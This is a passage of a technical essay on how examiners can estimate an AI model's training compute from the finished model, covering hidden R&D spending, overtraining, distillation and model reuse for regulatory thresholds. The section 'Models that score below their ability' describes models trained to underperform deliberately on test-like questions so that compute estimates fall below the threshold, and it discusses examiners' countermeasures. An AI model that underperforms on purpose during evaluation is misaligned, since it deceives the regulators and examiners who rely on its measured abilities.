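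Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For most of the others, it estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. The total for the final runs was about $500 million. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

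Denain and Wu estimated the share of research and development spending that went to final runs at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock market filings disclose their compute spending. Their estimates imply that total research and development spending was 10.4 times the cost of final runs for OpenAI, 8.1 times for Z.ai and 4.4 times for MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that run, the multiple for MiniMax would be about 8. Spending outside final runs went to experiments, synthetic data, models that were never released and other research.

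The gap in operations is probably smaller than the gap in spending. If OpenAI's experiments got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs did, its total would be 5.7 times the final runs instead of 10.4. Estimating development compute for a single model rather than a whole company requires deciding how to divide the compute of an experiment that informed five models. Whether a legal threshold counts that experiment is a separate question. The 2024 shares may also be out of date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

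Even so, a factor of 5 to 10 is large compared with most of the errors discussed so far, and an examiner has almost no way to detect it from the finished model. Two companies could release identical files even if one got the training recipe right the first time and the other needed fifty attempts.

### Models that score below their ability

Some estimates are low because the model scored below its ability, not because its training used extra compute. On the previous section's curve for an invented benchmark, a score of 75% gives an estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model gives wrong answers to one in five of the questions it could have got right, its score falls to 60% and the estimate falls to 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, even though the training was the same.

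A model can score below its ability by accident, if the examiner words the questions badly or gives it no room to reason, or if it refuses to answer. A developer can also cause this deliberately, by training the model to fail on questions that look like a test or by putting a filter in front of the API that degrades some of the answers. Such failures can lower the compute estimate by any amount, since a model that answers at random would appear to have had no training.

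An examiner with the weights can bypass the API's filters and measure the loss directly, or fine-tune the model briefly to see whether hidden abilities come back. If those attempts fail to reveal what is hidden, the compute estimate stays too low. It is then still a valid lower bound, though a weaker one, but it would be false as an upper bound.

### Overtraining: a worked example

Overtraining is the easiest to quantify of the causes that raise final-run compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, can be used to find the run that would have reached the same loss with the least compute, given the same kind of data and network. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

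1. **Loss of the actual model.** The parameter term, A/N^α, is 0.1745 and the data term, B/D^β, is 0.0840. They add up to 0.2585, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.2585 = 1.9485.
2. **The cheapest split.** Making a model 1% larger lowers the parameter term by about α% of its value, and using 1% less data raises the data term by about β% of its value. In the cheapest run these two changes cancel out, so α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. The parameter term must then be β/(α + β), or 45%, of 0.2585. That makes the two terms 0.1168 and 0.1418.
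3. **Size and data.** Solving each term gives N = (406.4/0.1168)^(1/0.34) = 26.1 billion parameters and D = (410.7/0.1418)^(1/0.28) = 2.3 trillion tokens.
4. **Compute.** By the 6ND rule, this run takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta used 2.0 times as much.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants are faulty. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as members of that team confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had worsened the fit. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

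With the re-fitted constants, the parameter and data terms of the loss for Llama 3 8B are 0.1733 and 0.0316. The run that reaches the same loss with the least compute has 33.8 billion parameters and 0.64 trillion tokens and takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so Meta used 5.5 times as much. The published constants give a much smaller factor because they treat a good deal of overtraining as optimal. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla model itself had 20, which is consistent with the re-fit.

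Both sets of constants describe networks and text from 2022, in experiments that used at most about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Llama 3 8B was trained on. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that the formula itself can be wrong by several percent when size and data are most out of balance, as they are here. Its version raises the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same form for ordinary training. Steps 2 to 4 still work with this version, because two runs with equal loss must have equal sums of the two terms whatever k and E are.

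| Constants | Cheapest equal run: parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Actual compute ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2022 fit, as published | 26.1 billion | 2.3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2.0 |
| Original 2022 fit, unrounded | 29.5 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 |
| 2024 re-fit | 33.8 billion | 0.64 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| *Skaling*, Farseer runs | 27.8 billion | 1.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.0 |
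| *Skaling*, Meta's own runs | 19.8 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5.6 |
| *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ordinary training | 30.7 billion | 0.49 trillion | 8.9 × 10²² | 8.1 |

The true factor could still lie outside this range of 2 to 8. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative constants that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But on artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

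Llama 3 8B is also an extreme case. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models with downloadable weights have been trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. That is about 400 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters gives a factor of 1.2 with the published constants and 2.2 with the re-fit. Larger models tend to be nearer the optimum. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen2-72B at 96 tokens per parameter and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B at 26.

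Training a model on too little data for its size also hides compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts early flagships such as GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two tokens per parameter. By the same method, Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP was 2.0 times the minimum needed for an equivalent model with the re-fit constants and 3.9 times with the published ones.

### Training that leaves almost no trace

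If a model's size stays fixed while its training data grows, the data term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E + A/N^α, but the compute keeps growing in proportion to the data. The 2024 re-fit gives the following figures for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training tokens | Actual FLOP | Predicted loss | Cheapest run with that loss | Actual ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.022 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
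| 150 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.004 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 33 |
| 1,500 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.996 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 260 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.990 | 3.3 × 10²³ | Unlimited |

An examiner who assumes compute-optimal training would attribute at most 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to this model, however long the developer trained it. With the published 2022 constants, that maximum rises to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still under the European threshold. The model's actual training compute would pass the threshold at about 208 trillion tokens.

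Even when the model's size is known, the predicted loss at 15 trillion tokens is only 1.6% above the loss with unlimited data. A 1.6% error in the loss therefore makes the result compatible with any amount of further training.

Few developers would pay for 1,500 trillion tokens, but they do have a commercial reason to train far past the optimum. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines the best way to train a model when users can draw several answers from it and need only one to be right. A budget of 140 billion operations per token served allows one attempt from a model with 70 billion parameters, or 70 attempts from a model with 1 billion. After accounting for this compute, the researchers predicted that small, heavily overtrained models would perform best. They confirmed this by training such models, though all had fewer than a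 billion parameters.

Some developers have trained on far more tokens per parameter than Meta did. Liquid AI's 2026 release announcement, *LFM2.5-350M*, describes a model with 350 million parameters whose pre-training the company extended from 10 to 28 trillion tokens. That is 80,000 tokens per parameter and about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. According to the loss formula, this is 30 times the least compute needed to reach the same loss with the published constants and 100 times with the re-fitted ones, although no one has tested either set anywhere near this many tokens per parameter. With the re-fitted constants, the last 18 trillion tokens lowered the loss by half a percent.

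Very long training can even make the released model worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training and then fine-tuned to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pre-training always did better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. An examiner judging by the fine-tuned model's performance would have missed about half of its pre-training compute.

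It is unclear how general this effect is. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had far fewer tokens per parameter than the ones that showed it. Roberts and colleagues also found overtrained models harder to fine-tune, but not enough to cancel their advantage.

An examiner who measures how much small weight changes harm a model might learn more about its learning-rate schedule than about how many tokens it was trained on. Springer and colleagues found that, in small networks, random changes to the weights did more harm the longer pre-training had lasted. But *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports a different result for quantization, which changes weights slightly by storing each one with fewer bits. In a network of 160 million parameters, 4-bit quantization did about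 as much harm after 12 billion tokens as after 100 billion, provided that the learning rate had come down at the end. Rofin and colleagues also attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate.

### Why the model cannot supply an upper bound

No test that examines only the finished model can set an upper limit on its training compute. A developer could set the learning rate to zero at the end of the run and keep going. Each further token would use the usual 6N FLOP but leave the weights unchanged, so the test would give the same result however much compute the developer added.

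These extra steps are arguably training in name only, but the same problem arises with real training. In the table above, the developer multiplies the compute by 100, and the model improves so little that an examiner could easily mistake the gain for measurement error. Therefore, no estimate from the finished model alone can be an upper bound on final-run compute, or on lineage or development compute, which are both at least as large.

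An examiner can still get an upper bound by assuming something about the developer or by using evidence from outside the model, such as hardware records. The obvious assumption is that nobody would train beyond some number of tokens per parameter, because the returns would be too small to justify the cost. But any such limit can turn out to be too low. A limit of 10,000 might have looked generous after Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, but Liquid AI's model used eight times that limit.

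## How far below the estimate can a distilled model's own training fall?

Distillation can make an estimate too high, whereas hidden compute makes it too low. The size of the overestimate depends on how much less training the student needs because it learns from a teacher.

### Why a teacher's output teaches more than raw text

In ordinary pre-training, the network learns from a hard target at each position in a text, which is the single token that actually came next. If the text reads "she poured herself a cup of tea", the network learns that "tea" was right here, but nothing about "coffee", which would have been almost as likely. It has to process many similar sentences to learn the proportions. A teacher model that processes the same sentence gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 45% for "tea", 35% for "coffee" and almost zero for "gravel". A student trained to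 match these probabilities, called soft targets, learns the proportions from that one sentence. Soft targets also make the corrections to the student's parameters vary less from one example to the next, as *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer* (2015) points out.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, tested distillation on a speech-recognition network with 85 million parameters. Trained on the full dataset, the network classified 58.9% of the test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. Trained on only 3% of the data, it classified 44.5% correctly with hard targets and 57.0% with soft targets. The student needed far less data, but its soft targets came from a model trained on the full dataset.

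Soft targets take up a lot of storage. In the experiments described next, the probabilities for a single token take up 129 kilobytes, so storing them for two trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes. Developers therefore tend to run the teacher during the student's training or store probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Anyone who can reach the teacher only through an API usually gets just its text. The student can still train on that text as if it were ordinary documents, but it then gets only one token per position, as in ordinary training. The advantage has to come from the content. For example, a teacher can write out every step of a solution, which most web pages don't.

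In a third variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the teacher corrects the student's own mistakes. This requires constant access to the teacher's weights. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a small mathematics model, notes that running the large model DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would take at least one extra server of H800 chips.

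### A scaling law for students

The most thorough evidence on how much distillation saves comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from soft targets alone. The researchers then fitted a formula to 697 student runs:

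L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L_ord))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L_ord is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants.

Under the formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder for a weak student to reproduce. Two teachers with the same loss should produce equally good students, whatever the teachers' size or training data. The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%, but it can't represent the runs in which a student outperformed a weaker teacher,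 because the penalty is always positive.

A better teacher lowers the first term, the teacher's own loss, but raises the second, the penalty. Each student therefore has a best teacher, and any stronger teacher makes the student worse. This is known as the capacity gap. With the fitted constants, a teacher with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has a loss of 1.573. For a student with 8 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens, the penalty is 0.325, so the student's loss is 1.898. With a weaker teacher, whose loss is 1.725, the penalty is only 0.159 and the student's loss is slightly lower, at 1.884.

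The gap also appears on benchmarks. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion parameters raised it by 2.8%. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and less training than the student helped a little. An examiner who learns that a model had a teacher therefore can't assume the teacher was large.

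### Four ways to count the teacher

The same 8-billion-parameter student shows how much depends on the accounting. Three costs are involved:

- The student's own training takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.
- The teacher has to process every token the student trains on. It makes only a forward pass, so this takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²³ FLOP if the teacher is dense.
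- The teacher's own training took 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four totals, each suited to a different situation.

| What the total includes | Where it fits | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | The teacher exists, and its outputs are already stored or shared among many students | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | The teacher exists but has to process the student's text | 8.5 × 10²³ |
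| Student's training and teacher's training | The developer trains a teacher and reuses its outputs for many students | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| All three | The developer trains a teacher for this one student | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

The student's lineage compute, the largest total, is 768 times its final-run compute, the smallest. The European threshold of 10²⁵ lies between the two.

The compute used to produce the teacher's outputs could reasonably be counted as part of the student's final run or left out. The teacher's chips are running while the student trains, but their work doesn't change the teacher's weights. If the teacher is fifty times the student's size, the choice changes the compute figure for the final run by a factor of 18.

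### If the teacher is free

When Busbridge and colleagues left the teacher's compute out of the count, distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger students. This is because a network's size limits how well it can predict text, however it is trained. Soft targets bring the student towards that limit faster but don't change it. With enough tokens, ordinary training matches distillation from the best possible teacher and beats distillation from any other.

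Their constants give a rough idea of the error this causes in a forensic estimate. The table below keeps the 8-billion-parameter student and the 400-billion-parameter teacher and varies only how long the student trains. For each case, it gives the compute of two ordinary runs that should reach the same loss. The first run trains a model of the student's size. The second uses the model size that needs the least compute, found by the method used earlier for Llama 3 8B.

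| Student's tokens | Student's own training | Ordinary run, same size and loss | Cheapest ordinary run, same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.3 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ | 6.2 × 10²² |

After 100 billion tokens, an examiner's estimate of the student's training compute would be more than three times the true figure. After a trillion, this teacher gives the student almost no advantage. The student is also overtrained by then, so an examiner who assumed compute-optimal training would underestimate its compute. After 15 trillion, the student would do better without this teacher, and both estimates are too low.

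These figures are extrapolations, since every teacher in the experiments had far fewer than 400 billion parameters. In the middle row, the predicted losses with and without the teacher differ by only 0.2%, well within the formula's error. With the best possible teacher, the saving at a trillion tokens would be a factor of about 1.7. The last row probably understates how well distillation would work, because a sensible developer would mix in ordinary text. Lu and Liu found that such mixtures generally did better than soft targets alone.

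Lu and Liu's measurements also suggest modest savings. Even with the most helpful teachers, their student, trained on 50 billion tokens, improved only about as much as it would have from ordinary training on 80 to 90 billion tokens, a saving of less than a factor of two. Busbridge and colleagues report that distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 took about three quarters of the ordinary compute, and that distilling one with 10 billion parameters to a loss of 2.2 took about half. They say these figures include the teacher's training, but that contradicts their main finding, so the figures presumably exclude it.

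### If the teacher's training counts

When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute used to train the teacher, distillation never beat ordinary training of a model of the same size. The two methods performed about equally well at very large compute budgets, and ordinary training did better at smaller ones.

Let C be the compute ordinary training would need to produce a model of the student's size and loss. If distillation saves no compute over ordinary training once the whole lineage is counted, the student's lineage used at least C. An examiner who assumes compute-optimal training gets a figure no higher than C, because the least compute that reaches this loss at any model size can't exceed the least that reaches it at the student's size. Either estimate is then a lower bound on lineage compute, even where it is far too high for the final run.

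The estimates can be far below the compute used by the whole lineage. In the example with a trillion tokens, the estimates were 3.3 × 10²² and 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the lineage took 3.7 × 10²⁵. A developer trying to save compute might have trained the ideal teacher, which with these constants would have about 91 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The lineage would then take 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, still twelve times the compute of an ordinary run with the same result.

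Busbridge and colleagues say they should have expected this, since otherwise training through a teacher would fit a body of text better than training on it directly. Their argument is plausible but not a proof, because no training run of limited length fits its data perfectly, so a two-stage method could in principle do better. The bound on lineage therefore rests on experiments that were narrow in several ways.

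Busbridge and colleagues used one collection of English web text and taught the student only with soft targets. They expect their broader findings to hold for generated text but did not test this, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the known scaling relationships as limited to pre-training on existing text. The teacher and student also shared a training recipe. If a developer trained the teacher with a much better method than the reference recipe, the whole lineage could take less compute than the estimate.

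The experiments measured loss, while most forensic estimates rely on benchmarks. Accuracy followed loss closely on simple English tasks, but most of the models scored close to chance on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Lu and Liu's results allow a partial check on benchmarks. In one experiment, the teacher and student each had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The student's average accuracy was 1.5% higher than with ordinary training. Here too, ordinary training was the better use of compute. Training a single model on 100 billion tokens took less compute than training the pair, and it raised accuracy by about 4.5% over the same baseline.

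### An exception in reinforcement learning

The bound on lineage looks weakest for reinforcement learning. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, at equal compute. Distillation usually did worse when the teacher was a ready-made outside model. A student with 4 billion parameters reached 46.4% on a coding benchmark after 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of GRPO. When distilled from a teacher with 8 billion parameters, the same student peaked at 36.7%, after 45.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

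Distillation did much better when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been through GRPO. On mathematics, GRPO took 10.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach 33.9% accuracy, and a fresh student could then match that through distillation with 0.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one fiftieth as much. An examiner who saw only the second student would overestimate the compute used in this stage of its training by a factor of about fifty. Including the teacher's GRPO brings the total to 10.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly more than GRPO alone, so the bound on lineage holds.

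An estimate can be too high even when the teachers' training is counted. To produce one model with two skills, researchers trained one copy with GRPO on mathematics and another on coding, then distilled both into a single student. Training the two teachers and the student took 42% less compute in total than reaching the same performance by applying GRPO to both subjects at once. An examiner who assumed joint training would overestimate the compute for this stage of the lineage by a factor of about 1.7. With four skills, the saving was 31.6%.

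For now, the exception makes little difference to a model's total, because the amounts are around 10¹⁹ FLOP, while pre-training a model of that size on just 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.9 × 10²¹. It will matter more if reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. Developers already use the method on large models. Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, all from 2026, as models that combine several specialist teachers in one student.

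### Larger savings in the older literature

Some well-known figures are much larger than the factors of two to four above, but they are all out of date and don't all measure the same thing.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) plots the performance of MiniLLM, a family of distilled models from 2023, against training compute. The best distilled models match undistilled ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. An examiner needs this comparison because it holds performance fixed.

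DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, took 3% as much compute to train as BERT, according to Epoch AI. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters. But the 3% is relative to BERT, not to an ordinarily trained model as good as DistilBERT. Ordinary training might have reached 97% of BERT's performance with much less compute than BERT used, since the last few percent of performance usually take the most. DistilBERT also started from half of BERT's layers, so some of the reduction comes from reused weights. An estimate of DistilBERT's compute would therefore probably be too high by less than a factor of 33.

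MiniMA, distilled from Meta's Llama 2 7B, used about 50 times less compute, but Pistillo and Villalobos cite that figure without comparing models at equal performance. They suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model, partly because distilled models can be a tenth of the size of their teachers. But a student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters takes as much compute to train as its teacher if it is trained on ten times as many tokens.

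A factor of ten is therefore a cautious allowance for pre-training, not a typical value or an upper limit. These studies don't rule out a larger compute saving on a particular benchmark, especially if the developer used the teacher model to write training data for it.

### Teachers behind current models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers were increasingly using distillation to pre-train the best small language models. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Each one's lineage compute therefore includes all of Behemoth's training compute, so adding up the lineage compute of several Llama 4 models to find Meta's total would count Behemoth more than once.

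Alibaba uses distillation after pre-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six small models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, that first learn from answers written by larger models. They then write their own answers and learn to match the probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. Because this is fine-tuning, the 6ND rule still gives the right figure for pre-training. An estimate based on benchmark scores is more likely to be too high, because the examiner may attribute to pre-training points that the student gained from its teacher.

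Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, also carries a teacher's compute into the student, but less visibly. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls phi-4 an extreme case. That is far less than in the worked example, where the teacher's outputs took 17 times as much compute as the student's training. The teacher in that example processed every token of the student's text, whereas generated text can be a small part of the training data, and a developer can train on it several times or use it for several models.

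The 25% covers only the writing of the text. GPT-4o's own training, which OpenAI carried out, is also part of phi-4's lineage.

It is also becoming harder to say which models belong to a lineage. Web pages now contain a great deal of text written by AI models, and a developer who collects them trains on the output of many teachers without choosing any. Taken literally, the definition of lineage compute would include the training of every one of those models. To get a usable number, an examiner has to limit which teachers count, for example to those whose output the developer deliberately generated or selected.

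### What a small student can and cannot pick up

The size of the error also depends on what the examiner tests. Lu and Liu found that distillation improved predictions more on unfamiliar kinds of text (by up to 8.9%) than on the kind the student had trained on (by up to 4.3%). Some weak teachers made the student worse on the kind of text it had trained on while improving its benchmark scores. In those cases, measuring loss on text like the training data would show little or no help from the teacher.

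Skill at mathematics seems to fit into small models fairly well. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for distilled models that handle both images and text. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.6% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.9%. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two broad tests of knowledge, the smaller model was more than four points behind. The two models may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it agrees with Li's finding that size explains scores on obscure facts much better than scores on hard science questions.

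Rare facts are difficult to pass on because the student has to store each one, and its size limits how many it can hold, whatever the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw a related problem in students with 198 million parameters. As the teachers got larger, the students matched the teachers' confident predictions well but increasingly gave too little probability to less certain ones, perhaps because rare events are hard for small students to learn.

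An examiner who suspects that a model was distilled could therefore give more weight to its recall of obscure facts than to its performance in mathematics. Distillation would then inflate the estimate less, but the estimate would mostly reflect the model's size rather than its training compute.

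## How much compute does starting from an existing model save?

A student model trained by distillation still has to learn its own weights, but a developer who already has an earlier model's weights can skip some or all of that training. Anyone can copy the 16-gigabyte file that holds Llama 3 8B in a few minutes, with no floating-point operations. So even if a company has a very capable model, we can't infer a minimum amount of compute that the company used for a final training run.

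Someone still had to train the original, though, so a copy has the same lineage compute. A result from theoretical computer science helps explain why copying a model is faster than training it.

### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure of how long an object must have taken to compute. His essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) explains it using the programs that could print a given string of bits. The shortest such program is the most plausible account of where the string came from, because a longer one contains unnecessary assumptions. The string's depth is roughly the time the shortest program takes to run.

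A million zeros are shallow, since a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits are shallow too, because the shortest program contains the digits and prints them. A table of the best move in every chess position with seven pieces is much deeper. The rules of chess fit into a short program, but working out the table from them takes a great deal of computation.

Bennett's exact definition also covers programs slightly longer than the shortest. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any claim that the string was produced more quickly therefore requires at least s bits of arbitrary assumptions.

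Bennett used this definition to prove that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He calls this the slow growth law. A fast process can still copy a deep string, because a thousand copies are hardly deeper than one. Bennett compares this to a flask of sterile nutrient, where bacteria will not quickly arise from nothing, but a single bacterium will soon fill the flask with descendants.

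A model's weights seem to be deep in this sense. The training code, the data and the random starting point fully specify them, but producing the weights from these takes a long computation. If there is no shortcut, someone must have done that computation, though the weights file doesn't necessarily show who. A company that has the weights but didn't do the computation must have got them from someone who did.

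This is only an analogy, because nobody has proved that any model's weights are deep. A proof would have to rule out every faster way of producing them, including training methods not yet invented. Depth is also a property of one exact file, whereas an examiner usually starts from a model's abilities, and a different file with the same abilities might take far less work to produce. *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) shows that a slow growth law also holds for two versions of depth based on more limited computers, but its results concern infinite sequences and don't give a number of operations for a particular file.

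Jukic, in an essay on logical depth and neural networks, points out that internet text is itself the product of long processes, so a network trained on it inherits some of the text's depth. Bennett's relative depth accounts for this by measuring how long it takes to compute one object when another is already available. A model's weights may be deep relative to its training text but very shallow relative to an earlier model's weights.

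### Agents that learn from earlier agents

Most developers who reuse a model also train it further or change it, so they save only part of the compute. Some of the most careful measurements of this saving come from reinforcement learning in games, where researchers count the frames of play an agent needs to reach a given score.

In kickstarting, a new agent plays a game and is rewarded both for scoring and for acting as an earlier agent, its teacher, would have in the same position. The weight on matching the teacher falls over time so that the new agent can overtake it. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues tested this in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) on 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, such as finding a way through a maze.

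With one small teacher, a larger student needed 6.92 times fewer frames than an agent trained from scratch to reach a score of 30, but only 1.53 times fewer to reach 50. The teacher's final score was 39.7, so it could help much less beyond that point. With a separate expert teacher for each task, the student reached 50 in 0.85 billion frames, 9.58 times fewer than the 8.14 billion needed from scratch. It later reached 70, which the agent trained from scratch did not reach in 10 billion frames.

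These factors leave out the teachers' training. The small teacher had played 10 billion frames, more than the larger agent needed to reach 50 from scratch, although each frame took less compute because the teacher's network was smaller. The factor of 9.58 is therefore a saving in the student's own training and is a poor guide to the compute used by the whole lineage.

Reincarnation is a broader term for reusing the weights, data or behaviour of an earlier agent. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 15 for matching the earlier agent and 2 to 5 for surpassing it. They cite *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), whose main examples on Atari games give factors of 20 and 2.

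The factor of 20 comes from an agent that had already trained for 200 million frames. After 20 million more, it matched an agent trained from scratch for 400 million. Including the earlier training, the total is 220 million frames, a little over half of the 400 million. But the extra training also used a different learning rule, so reuse may not explain all of the saving.

Agarwal and colleagues got the factor of 2 by using the improved agent to teach a larger and more modern network. The new agent needed 50 million frames to nearly match what the same network achieved from scratch in 100 million. Including the teacher's training, the total was at least 270 million frames, so reuse saved nothing overall.

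### Enlarging a small model or cutting down a large one

A developer can also train a small model, enlarge it by adding layers or widening existing ones, and continue training. The enlarged model learns faster than one that starts from random weights because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect six studies of this technique, called model growth or model expansion, and report that it saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

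The top of that range, 76.4%, is for an image model. The same method saved 39.2% on BERT-Base and 59.9% on a small GPT-style model. Another method saved 44.7% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. For these language models, an examiner who assumed training from scratch would overestimate the compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

Whether the lineage also took less compute than an ordinary run depends on how much was used to train the small model. The method that saved 44.7% started from a model half the size of the final one. If that smaller model had trained on as many tokens as the larger one, it would have taken about half as much compute as an ordinary run, which is more than the 44.7% saved. But Pistillo and Villalobos also plot a case in which growth halved the compute and training the small model took only 1% of the total. An estimate based on ordinary training would then be about twice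 the compute of the final run, and also about twice that of the lineage. Growth of this kind is a more efficient training method, and counting the compute of earlier models does not correct the overestimate.

In pruning, the developer removes the least important layers or connections from a large parent model, then trains what remains to recover lost performance. Because the parent is larger than the pruned model, training it usually accounts for most of the lineage's compute. DistilBERT's low training compute is only partly due to pruning, since its developers also used distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos give no separate figure for pruning.

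### Why reuse may save little at the frontier

Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) that reusing existing models saves only a modest amount of compute for companies training the largest models. He reasoned that compute budgets have grown so fast that all earlier runs combined used little compute compared with the newest one.

Barnett uses C for the compute actually used in a training run and A, or adjusted compute, for the compute needed to reach the same performance from scratch. If A/C is 2, reuse has halved the compute needed. An examiner whose reference recipe is training from scratch would overstate the final run's compute by a factor of A/C, even with a perfect estimate of A.

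In his model of kickstarting, each run adds its own compute to a fraction α of the adjusted compute behind the previous model, and the budget grows by a factor r from one run to the next:

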